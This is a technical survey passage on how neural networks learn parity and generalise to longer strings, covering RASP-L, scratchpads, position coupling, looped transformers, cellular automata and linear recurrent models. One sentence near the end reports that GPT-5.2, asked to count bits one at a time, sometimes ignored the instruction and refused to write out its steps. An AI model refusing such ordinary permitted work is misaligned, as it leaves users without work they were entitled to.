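### The RASP-L conjecture

Zhou and colleagues deliberately built such labels into the input while testing a conjecture, based on the programming language RASP, about which tasks transformers can extend to longer inputs. RASP's instructions correspond to the parts of a transformer. Some apply a function at each position separately, like an MLP, and others select the positions that meet a condition and average their values, like an attention head. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

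RASP includes some operations that a transformer can represent but is unlikely to learn. RASP-L, the "learnable" version, leaves these out. Its numbers must all be small integers, and its programs may compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one, but may not do any other arithmetic on positions.

According to the conjecture, a transformer trained until it fits its data is likely to generalise to longer inputs under three conditions:

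- A single transformer can solve the task at every length.
- The solution can be written as a simple RASP-L program.
- The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails on other inputs.

As far as Zhou and colleagues can tell, computing parity in a single pass does not meet the second condition. Like C-RASP, RASP-L cannot update a running parity bit by bit, and counting the ones instead produces totals on longer strings that are larger than any in training. In their experiments, networks trained without written steps were no better than chance on strings five or more tokens longer than the training strings. These networks also failed to fit the training strings, although Shaw and colleagues' networks fit training strings of up to 20 bits.

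Their scratchpad makes each step simple. A letter precedes every bit, so 00110 becomes a0b0c1d1e0, and the model writes +c−d+. A plus sign means the number of ones so far is even, and a minus sign means it is odd. The model starts with a plus and then, for each 1 in turn, writes its letter followed by the opposite sign.

After writing a letter, the model only has to reverse the last sign. After writing a sign, it has to find the first 1 after the last letter. No step requires it to work out a position from the length of the string. The scratchpad skips the zeros, so a string with $k$ ones takes $2k+1$ tokens, however many zeros it contains.

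Zhou and colleagues trained six-layer transformers from scratch on this format. They packed several examples into each training input and shifted them so that every position code received some training. They tested 20 runs for each maximum training length on strings of 50 bits, counting an output as correct only if every token was right. Some of the runs trained on strings of up to 30 bits were perfect, as were all of those trained on up to 40 bits.

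In a different scratchpad format, the model first wrote the number of ones modulo 10 and then the parity. This is the sum-and-modulo algorithm with one intermediate result, and people may find it more natural than the letter format. Networks learned it faster than parity without steps but more slowly than the letter format, even though the letter format has much longer outputs. None of the runs generalised to 50 bits to any significant degree. The number of ones modulo 10 determines the parity, so the first token the model has to write is at least as hard to compute as the answer.

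Written steps can make an easy task harder. Transformers learn to find the most frequent symbol in a sequence without a scratchpad, even when the sequence is longer than those in training. When Zhou and colleagues added a scratchpad for which they knew no short RASP-L program, accuracy fell on both the steps and the final answer.

The conjecture correctly predicted the effects of several format changes, which is better evidence than an explanation of old results would be. It is still an informal rule. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that trained networks contain the RASP-L program, and they cannot predict how far beyond the training lengths a network will generalise. There is also no practical way to find the shortest program for a task, so people may conclude that no short program exists only because nobody has thought of one.

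### Giving each bit and its step the same position code

Letters change the text of the problem. Cho and colleagues leave the text alone and change the position codes instead, with a method called position coupling. Each input bit shares its code with the running parity that the model writes for it:

| Token | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | = | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position code | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

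At the equals sign, which has code 1, the model needs the bit with code 2. After writing the first running parity, which also has code 2, it needs the bit with code 3. The code it needs is always one higher than the current token's, however long the string is. This replaces the changing distance of $n$ places with a fixed distance of one. During training the codes start from a random number, so that the model also learns the higher ones.

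Cho and colleagues compared position coupling with three other ways of handling positions, on transformers with six layers and 25 million parameters. Without a scratchpad, all three fell to about 50% accuracy on strings slightly longer than the training strings. With a scratchpad, the transformers without position codes and those with a relative code called FIRE did well up to about 35 bits. Transformers with both a scratchpad and position coupling were nearly perfect up to 100 bits.

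The last figure may understate what the model had learned. The model had 101 position codes, including one for the equals sign, so it could label at most 100 bits. These scores count only the final answer, but near-perfect accuracy after 100 steps still requires a very low error rate per step. With a 1% error rate, accuracy would have been about 57%.

### Restricting attention to a window

Duan, Shi and Xu (2023), in *From Interpolation to Extrapolation*, went further and fixed which positions the model could attend to. They describe their model as the first transformer to learn parity with perfect accuracy and length generalisation. It has to write out all the running parities, ending with the answer, rather than produce the answer in one step.

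Duan and colleagues use a network with an encoder, which reads the bits, and a decoder, which writes the running parities. A fixed mask lets each decoder position attend only to itself, the previous output, and a window of three input bits around the one it needs. The window moves along the string as the model writes. Duan and colleagues note that the mask avoids Hahn's limit on the influence of a single bit, because each step depends on only a few tokens.

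They measured length in decimal digits because they generated numbers and then converted them to binary. The training numbers went up to $2^{20}$, or about 20 bits, and the longest test numbers had 60 decimal digits, or about 200 bits.

| Method | 6 digits (about 20 bits) | 10 digits (about 33 bits) | 60 digits (about 200 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratchpad only | 29.23% | 0.29% | 0% |
| Scratchpad and window | 100% | 100% | 100% |

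When the window was used, the network scored the same with or without position codes. An answer counted as correct only if every running parity was correct, so mistakes that cancel out could not have raised the score at 200 bits.

The same strict scoring makes the plain scratchpad look worse than it was. Duan and colleagues say it did worse than transformers that answer directly, which they cite as 52% to 53% accurate. But guessing is right 50% of the time when the answer is one bit, and about one time in a million when all 20 running parities must be right. A network that got 94% of its steps right, with independent errors, would write a perfect 20-bit scratchpad about 29% of the time. Its final answer would be right about 54% of the time, no worse than answering directly.

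The window also supplies much of the algorithm. Like the compiled attention heads in Shaw and colleagues' trace supervision experiments, it sets which positions the network attends to, so the network only has to learn what to compute from them. Duan and colleagues' method finds suitable attention patterns automatically by taking them from a network trained on short inputs and extending them to longer ones. The method worked for addition but could not be used for parity, because the plain network had not learned even the short strings well enough to provide a useful pattern.

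### Hiding all but the last step

The inductive scratchpad of Abbe and colleagues leaves the network free to search the input but hides the earlier steps. The scratchpad consists of a series of states, and the model computes each one from the question and the previous state alone:

$$s_i = g(Q, s_{i-1}),$$

where $Q$ is the question and $g$ is the same function at every step. An attention mask hides all older states. The position codes also start again for each state, so the tenth state looks to the model just like the second. An ordinary scratchpad grows with every step, and after enough steps it is longer than any the model has seen.

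For parity, Abbe and colleagues scatter the bits over a row of 60 places and leave the others blank. Each state contains the place of a bit, its value and the running parity. Their shorter example has 12 places, numbered from 0, and the bits 011001:

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| Bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | end |
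| Running parity | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The place number has the same purpose as Zhou and colleagues' letters. The model looks for the next filled place after the one it has just written. The blanks let bits appear anywhere in the row, so training uses all 60 position codes even though no training string has more than 30 bits.

A transformer with about 10 million parameters, trained on strings of 1 to 30 bits, generalised well to 50 bits. At 55 bits, the results depended on the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. The tests went up to 60 bits, which fill every place in the row. Training strings always left at least 30 places blank, so the longest test strings differed from them in spacing as well as length.

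A graph task gives clearer evidence that hiding old states matters. The model had to follow a chain of connections from one point, for 6 steps in training and 12 in the test. With an ordinary scratchpad it learned the training examples perfectly but failed the test, which it passed with an inductive scratchpad. The graph stayed the same size, so the input was no longer in the test than in training, and the number of steps alone was enough to make the ordinary scratchpad fail.

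Abbe and colleagues compare their parity result with earlier ones, counting a length as learned if the typical run exceeds 80% accuracy. By this standard, their method generalises from 30 bits to 55, Zhou and colleagues' method using letters from 30 to 50, and Anil and colleagues' combination of prompting and fine-tuning from 8 to 20. Abbe and colleagues call the comparison rough because the models, input formats and tests all differ. The methods that generalise furthest all direct the network to the next bit, through the text, the position codes or the attention mask.

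### Why intermediate steps make parity easier to learn

A scratchpad is not necessary for a transformer to be able to represent parity, as the hand-built networks prove. Its main benefit is for learning, and Abbe and colleagues have a theory of when it helps. They define the globality degree of a task as the smallest number of input tokens that give some usable information about the answer, when the learner also knows how often each symbol occurs in the input. Formally, it is the size of the smallest set of positions $S$ for which

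$$I(X_S, \hat{P}_X; Y) = n^{-O(1)}.$$

Here $X_S$ denotes the tokens at those positions, $\hat{P}_X$ is the frequency of each symbol, $Y$ is the answer, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The right-hand side allows the information to shrink as inputs get longer, but no faster than some power of $1/n$. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to do better than chance if and only if the globality degree stays bounded as $n$ grows.

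The parity of the first half of $n$ bits has globality degree $n/2$, because any set that leaves out one of the relevant bits gives no information about the answer, and neither does the total number of ones. Earlier results had shown that standard networks cannot learn such parities in a reasonable time as $n$ grows. If the model writes the running parity after each relevant bit, every step depends on only two tokens and the globality degree drops to 2. In experiments, transformers with this scratchpad learned the parity of the first 200 of 400 bits without difficulty. All ten random seeds succeeded, although some needed more training than others.

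Full parity is different because the number of ones determines the answer. Its globality degree is therefore 0 even without a scratchpad, and the theory predicts that some ordinary transformer can learn it at a fixed length. Abbe and colleagues expect such a network to average all the bits and memorise the right answer for each of the $n+1$ possible averages. This is the sum-and-modulo algorithm with a lookup table, and a table learned from short strings has no entries for larger counts. For full parity, the explanation for why a scratchpad helps with longer strings therefore has to come from the update rule, which is the same at every length, and not from the theory.

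The theory also suggests that a scratchpad is of little use by itself. Abbe and colleagues consider a model that can write anything before answering but is trained only on its final answer. They conjecture that such a model can learn no more than one without a scratchpad, and they prove a version of this for a graph task under several technical assumptions. If so, a model would need the running parities as training targets to learn a parity over half of the bits.

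### Existing language models

Large language models now write out their reasoning routinely, without any training on a special parity format. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) includes parity among twelve tasks for Qwen3-8B, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters. The figures are averages over five runs:

| Model | Accuracy on parity | Average length of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
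| Qwen3-8B without written reasoning | 49.6% | none |
| Qwen3-8B with written reasoning | 76.5% | 10,550 characters |
| 7-billion-parameter model trained on the tasks | 98.3% | 1,699 characters |

Without written reasoning, Qwen3-8B did no better than chance on parity. With it, the model still gave a wrong answer or ran past the 32,768-token limit nearly a quarter of the time. Written reasoning helped more on a task called Cycle, raising accuracy from 45% to 93%.

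The model with the best score was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs instead of prescribing each step. Its reasoning was about a sixth as long and followed a predictable pattern. Abbe and colleagues' conjecture about unsupervised scratchpads concerns networks trained from scratch, so this result does not refute it. A pretrained model can already write some useful steps, and further training can make them more frequent. Both models are small by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what the leading models can do.

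What a model writes matters more than how much it writes. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) gives examples from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on majority, with lists of 25 bits and the model's hidden reasoning switched off. In one example, the model wrongly stated that there were 13 ones and therefore a majority. It wrote the count in a single step, like the networks that had to write the number of ones modulo 10. In another, it listed the positions of all the ones, counted 12 and answered correctly. On parity, a miscount by one would always give the wrong answer.

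Telling GPT-5.2 to count one bit at a time did not reliably produce a running count. The model sometimes did not follow the instruction, and in some cases it refused to write out the steps.

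## Repeating the same layer: looped transformers and other recurrent designs

A looped transformer applies the same layer, or block of layers, repeatedly, feeding the output vectors of each repetition into the next. This gives it extra passes without writing any tokens, whereas a transformer with a scratchpad gets one pass through its layers for each token it writes. With $n$ repetitions for $n$ bits, a looped transformer has enough sequential steps to update a running parity one bit at a time, so longer strings take more repetitions but no new weights.

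Sharing weights does not by itself lead training to this algorithm. Shaw and colleagues trained a network with relative positions that applied one shared layer 40 times to every string. That was enough repetitions for all their test strings, but the network did not learn the algorithm. Training only required the right answer after the 40th repetition, so a network that counted the ones early and then kept the result fitted the data just as well.

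### One repetition per bit

In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) made the number of repetitions depend on the input length. RASP-L, the restricted programming language behind Zhou and colleagues' conjecture, has no loops, and no RASP-L program for parity is known. Fan and colleagues therefore consider tasks that a transformer can solve by repeating one RASP-L program $T(n)$ times for an input of length $n$, with some fixed processing before and after. For parity, $T(n) = n$.

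Their parity program keeps a row of partial answers, all 0 at first. Each repetition shifts the bits one place to the right and takes the exclusive-or of the shifted bits and the partial answers. The result appears at a marker just after the last bit. For 1101, the marker receives the bits in reverse order:

| Repetition | Bit arriving at the marker | Partial answer there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
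| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

Here the running parity stays in one place and the bits move past it, whereas in the Sequential (Relative) program the running parity moves along the bits. Extra repetitions don't change the result, because only zeros arrive after the fourth repetition.

The program proves only that a suitable repeated step exists, and the trained network could have learned a different one. The network had a single layer with 64 attention heads and no position codes. It added the original input to the current vectors before each repetition, which kept the bits available throughout. Training began with the shortest strings and worked up to about 20 bits. Each $n$-bit string went through the layer $n$ times, and the loss compared only the final output with the correct answer.

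Training thus teaches the same layer to produce the answer after seven repetitions for a 7-bit string and after six for a 6-bit string. Fan and colleagues expect this to favour a step that can be reused at any point. The loss does not require such a step, since the layer could count all the ones at once and keep the result through the remaining repetitions.

The results suggest that the network learned something reusable. It was nearly perfect on strings of more than 40 bits, whereas a network that knew only the parities of counts of ones up to 20 and guessed the rest would score about 78% on random 40-bit strings.

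Fan and colleagues compared their looped transformer with three transformers trained to predict the next token: one with 20 separate layers, one that also had 20 dummy "pause" tokens before the answer, and one that repeated a single layer 20 times on every string. All three generalised less well. The third is the most informative comparison because it also shares weights across repetitions but cannot adapt the number of repetitions. It improved on the plain transformer in tasks such as addition and copying, but Fan and colleagues do not mention parity among them. Because the three baselines also produced their output differently, Fan and colleagues tested a fixed number of repetitions with their own output format, and varying the number generally worked better.

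### Deciding when to stop

The simplest rule at test time is to repeat the layer $n$ times for a string of $n$ bits. For parity, applying this rule requires only the string's length, but someone must first know that one repetition per bit is the right number.

Fan and colleagues also tried a rule based on confidence. The network runs for up to $T_{\max}$ repetitions, and the rule selects

$$T = \arg\min_{1 \leq t \leq T_{\max}} \mathcal{L}\big(f_t(x), \hat{y}_t\big),$$

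where $f_t(x)$ is the output after $t$ repetitions, $\hat{y}_t$ is the answer that this output makes most likely, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy. When they applied the rule to all test strings of one length together, it picked a repetition with nearly perfect accuracy. For parity, it worked less well on individual strings. In addition and copying, the output stayed the same for a while once it was correct, whereas in parity it kept changing. The hand-written program would have kept its answer, so the trained network cannot have been running exactly that program.

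*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* trained networks on strings of 1 to 40 bits with at most six repetitions, using a loss that scored the answer after every repetition instead of only the last. The best stopping rule, which ended the computation once the probability of the most likely answer passed a threshold, reached 99.6% accuracy after an average of 1.30 repetitions. Networks that learned when to stop through a built-in gate averaged 1.77 or 2.37 repetitions for the same accuracy.

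The test strings were no longer than the training strings, so these scores do not measure length generalisation. However, the strings averaged about 20 bits, so the scores show that a looped transformer can solve parity without processing one bit per repetition. Scoring the network's answer after the first repetition rewards it for answering immediately, which favours counting all the ones at once. The network could instead merge neighbouring blocks in pairs, because one repetition can contain several layers.

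### What a trained network does in each repetition

A network of Fan and colleagues' kind would have the answer after $n$ repetitions at every length if it processed exactly one bit per repetition. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained three one-layer networks on strings of 1 to 20 bits, again with $n$ repetitions for $n$ bits, but supplied the input only before the first repetition. On much longer strings, accuracy after $n$ repetitions was poor, and the repetition at which the networks answered correctly moved steadily away from the $n$-th.

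Wu and colleagues then froze each network and trained a linear map, on strings of 20 to 40 bits, to adjust the vectors between repetitions:

| Network | Drift per 100 bits | Accuracy, 101–500 bits | Drift with map | Accuracy with map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 later | 35% | 0.33 earlier | 56% |
| 2 | 1.31 later | 44% | 1.73 later | 45% |
| 3 | 0.96 earlier | 45% | 0.18 earlier | 74% |

The scores can fall below 50% partly because an answer counted as correct only if any padding tokens after it were also right. In the third network, the map reduced the drift and accuracy rose sharply on shorter inputs, but between 505 and 1,000 bits the map lowered it from 48% to 36%. In the second network, accuracy rose slightly although the drift got worse, so timing is only part of the problem.

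A drift of about one repetition in a hundred would make more sense if some continuous quantity changed by slightly the wrong amount in each repetition than if the network read separate bits one by one, which would make the drift hard to explain. Wu and colleagues estimated the drift by fitting a wave with a period of four repetitions to the accuracy, but caution that the fit does not establish an oscillation inside the network.

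Their main experiments, on following a path through a graph, also show that sharing weights does not determine what each repetition does. A network trained to find the node eight steps ahead in eight repetitions advanced mostly one node at a time on some paths and two at a time on others. Only the final answer counted in training, so either pace was acceptable.

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, found a much more orderly process in the same type of network as Fan and colleagues, though they did not test parity. In their main task, the input names a starting entity and a list of relations to follow, and the network must name the entity at the end. The networks trained on inputs of up to 12 tokens. In each repetition, the answer position attended to the next relation and stored the current entity. On 15-token inputs, Liang and colleagues could read every intermediate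 entity from that position with 100% accuracy. When they replaced the stored entity with one from another example, the network applied its next relation to the replacement.

This is a position-by-position scan, and parity has the same form, with "keep" and "switch" as its two relations. Networks that Liang and colleagues trained on finite-state machines also stored a running state at the answer position. But the order of the steps usually matters in these tasks, so they can't be solved by counting the symbols. Parity can be, so a network trained on it may have learned a method other than the scan.

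Looped transformers can learn different kinds of scan. Liang and colleagues examined a second design, which receives the input once and trains with a random number of repetitions unrelated to the input's length. The intermediate entities appeared at successive input positions, advancing one or two positions per repetition. This scan is closer to Sequential (Relative).

Both designs failed on much longer inputs because their internal states deteriorated. On 30-token inputs, Fan and colleagues' type of network got only 5.5% of the next entities right over a range of late steps. Replacing its stored state with the one from a matching 20-token input raised this to 83.6%. The network could still apply the relations, but its stored state was no longer in a usable form. The networks rarely recovered after an error.

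### Forcing the network to merge in pairs

Chi and colleagues' RegularGPT allows only one algorithm, because its attention mask only lets it merge neighbouring blocks. Merging in pairs takes 6 layers for 40 bits and 9 for 500, and every layer uses the same weights. No layer receives all the ones together, so the network cannot learn a table that gives the parity for each count.

Chi and colleagues trained on strings of up to 40 bits and tested on 41 to 500, with three runs per design:

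| Design | Best run | Average |
|---|---|---|
| RegularGPT, merging two values | 100% | 100% |
| RegularGPT, merging three values | 100% | 88.7% |
| Recurrent network | 100% | 98.9% |
| Ordinary transformer | 52.3% | 50.1% |

Merging three values at a time needs fewer layers but makes each merge harder to learn. For parity, a merge has eight possible inputs instead of four, and the difference is greater for machines with more states. On a modular arithmetic task, the average score fell from 82.6% with two values to 20.5% with three.

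RegularGPT scored 100% whether 10% or 90% of the bits were ones. At the training length, the ordinary transformer scored 99.6% when half the bits were ones but 77.2% when 90% were, as one would expect if it had learned the counts of ones that were common in training.

The restriction suits finite-state machines better than ordinary text. Even with much larger blocks, RegularGPT's best perplexity (lower is better) at the training length of 512 tokens was 26.4, compared with about 24.5 for transformers with other position methods.

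### Local rules and a million bits

*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (Wei, 2026) tests parity on the longest inputs. Its model is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update by the same rule and receive information only from their neighbours. A small convolutional network with a few dozen parameters learns the rule. For parity, each cell has to take the exclusive-or of its own input bit and its left neighbour's state. The first cell is correct after one step, the second after two, and so on. Errors from updating too early are temporary, because each cell recomputes its state from its original input bit at every step.

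Wei trained the model on 16-bit strings and reports 100% accuracy at every tested length, up to a million bits (a single string). The model rounds every cell to 0 or 1 after each step, so small numerical errors cannot build up as they might in a looped transformer. It stops when no cell changes, which takes $n+1$ steps for $n$ bits.

Wei's learning problem is much easier than the one Fan and colleagues set, because the training data gave the correct next state for every update and the network only had to learn a rule with four cases. As with Shaw and colleagues' trace supervision, the architecture and the training data together supplied nearly the whole algorithm. The million-bit result shows that the learned rule is exact and that rounding keeps it stable, but not that the model could have learned the rule from strings and answers alone.

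Wei argues more broadly that any system that generalises must use local interactions, apply the same rule everywhere, and have stable discrete states. The hand-built transformers that count are counterexamples to the first requirement, because they attend to the whole string at once and still compute parity at every length. Locality may well make a correct solution easier to learn, but a correct solution can exist without it.

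Madan, Haresh and colleagues (2026) tested that weaker claim with images in *On Locality and Length Generalization in Visual Reasoning*. They scattered switches over a picture and asked whether an odd number were pressed. Their model was an LSTM that moved a small, sharp window from switch to switch, using a blurred view of the surroundings to navigate. After training on 2 to 10 switches, it stayed accurate on 11 to 20. When the same recurrent network received the whole sharp image at every step, it did about as well on the training range but failed with more switches. It still failed when it received the small window along with the full image.

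Recurrence was therefore not enough when the network could take in all the switches at once. Madan and colleagues attribute the failure to shortcuts learned from the full view. The successful model, however, had considerable help. It learned by imitating demonstrations of where to look next. Arrows in the picture connected the switches, and extra labels gave the value of each switch as it came into view. In a version without arrows, the model put black dots on the switches it had already visited and again generalised to more switches.

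### Linear recurrent models and the minus sign

An ordinary recurrent network has no trouble storing a running parity, but it must process its input one token at a time, which makes training slow. Linear recurrent models, such as the state-space model Mamba, avoid this by using a simpler update:

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t,$$

where $h_t$ is the stored state, and $a_t$ and $b_t$ can depend on the current input. Because updates of this form can be merged in pairs, a computer can process the whole string in about $\log_2 n$ rounds.

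Parity fits this update if the state is $+1$ for even and $-1$ for odd. The model sets $b_t = 0$ and multiplies the state by $-1$ at every one and by $+1$ at every zero. But the original Mamba allows only values of $a_t$ between 0 and 1. On a string of ones, $a$ and $b$ stay the same, so if $a < 1$ the state approaches a fixed value without alternating. If $a = 1$, the state grows by the same amount at every step, so it counts the ones, and later layers must compute the remainder modulo 2.

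Grazzi, Siems, Zela and colleagues (2024) proved in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* that linear RNNs cannot compute parity at every length with finite precision if all their multipliers are positive. In larger models $a_t$ is a matrix, and its eigenvalues act as the multipliers. Allowing eigenvalues down to $-1$ enabled both Mamba and the related model DeltaNet to learn parity. With this change, models with 1.3 billion parameters still trained stably and performed competitively at language modelling.

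The minus sign also has to depend on the input. A model that multiplies by $-1$ at every position would reverse its state at zeros as well as ones. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) recounts a proof by Sarrof and colleagues that models with fixed multipliers fail on parity even if some of the multipliers are negative, and argues that input dependence and negative eigenvalues must occur in the same layer. Harder tasks need more than a minus sign. Counting modulo 3, for instance, requires complex eigenvalues, which can represent a rotation by a third of a turn.

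### Sequential steps and total work

These designs differ in what the designer has to know about the task and in how many steps must follow one another:

| Design | Supplied in advance | Sequential steps for 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues' looped transformer | One repetition per bit | 1,000 |
| RegularGPT | Merging of neighbouring pairs | 10 |
| Wei's cellular automaton | Local updates, with every step labelled | 1,001 |
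| Madan and colleagues' LSTM | Small window, with demonstrations of where to look | At least one per switch |
| Linear recurrent model | Multipliers that depend on the input and can be negative | About 10 rounds, if merged in pairs |

Looping takes a lot of computation because every repetition applies attention to the whole string. In a transformer with a fixed number of layers, doubling the input length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons between positions. In Fan and colleagues' design, the number grows about eightfold because the number of repetitions also doubles. At 1,000 bits, each attention head makes about 500 million comparisons over all the repetitions. A scratchpad of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 million per head in each layer, since each new token is compared only with the tokens before it.

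Training also takes a lot of computation, because the gradient has to pass back through every repetition. Fan and colleagues trained on short strings partly for this reason. But their training data needed no written steps, only the answer and the number of repetitions.
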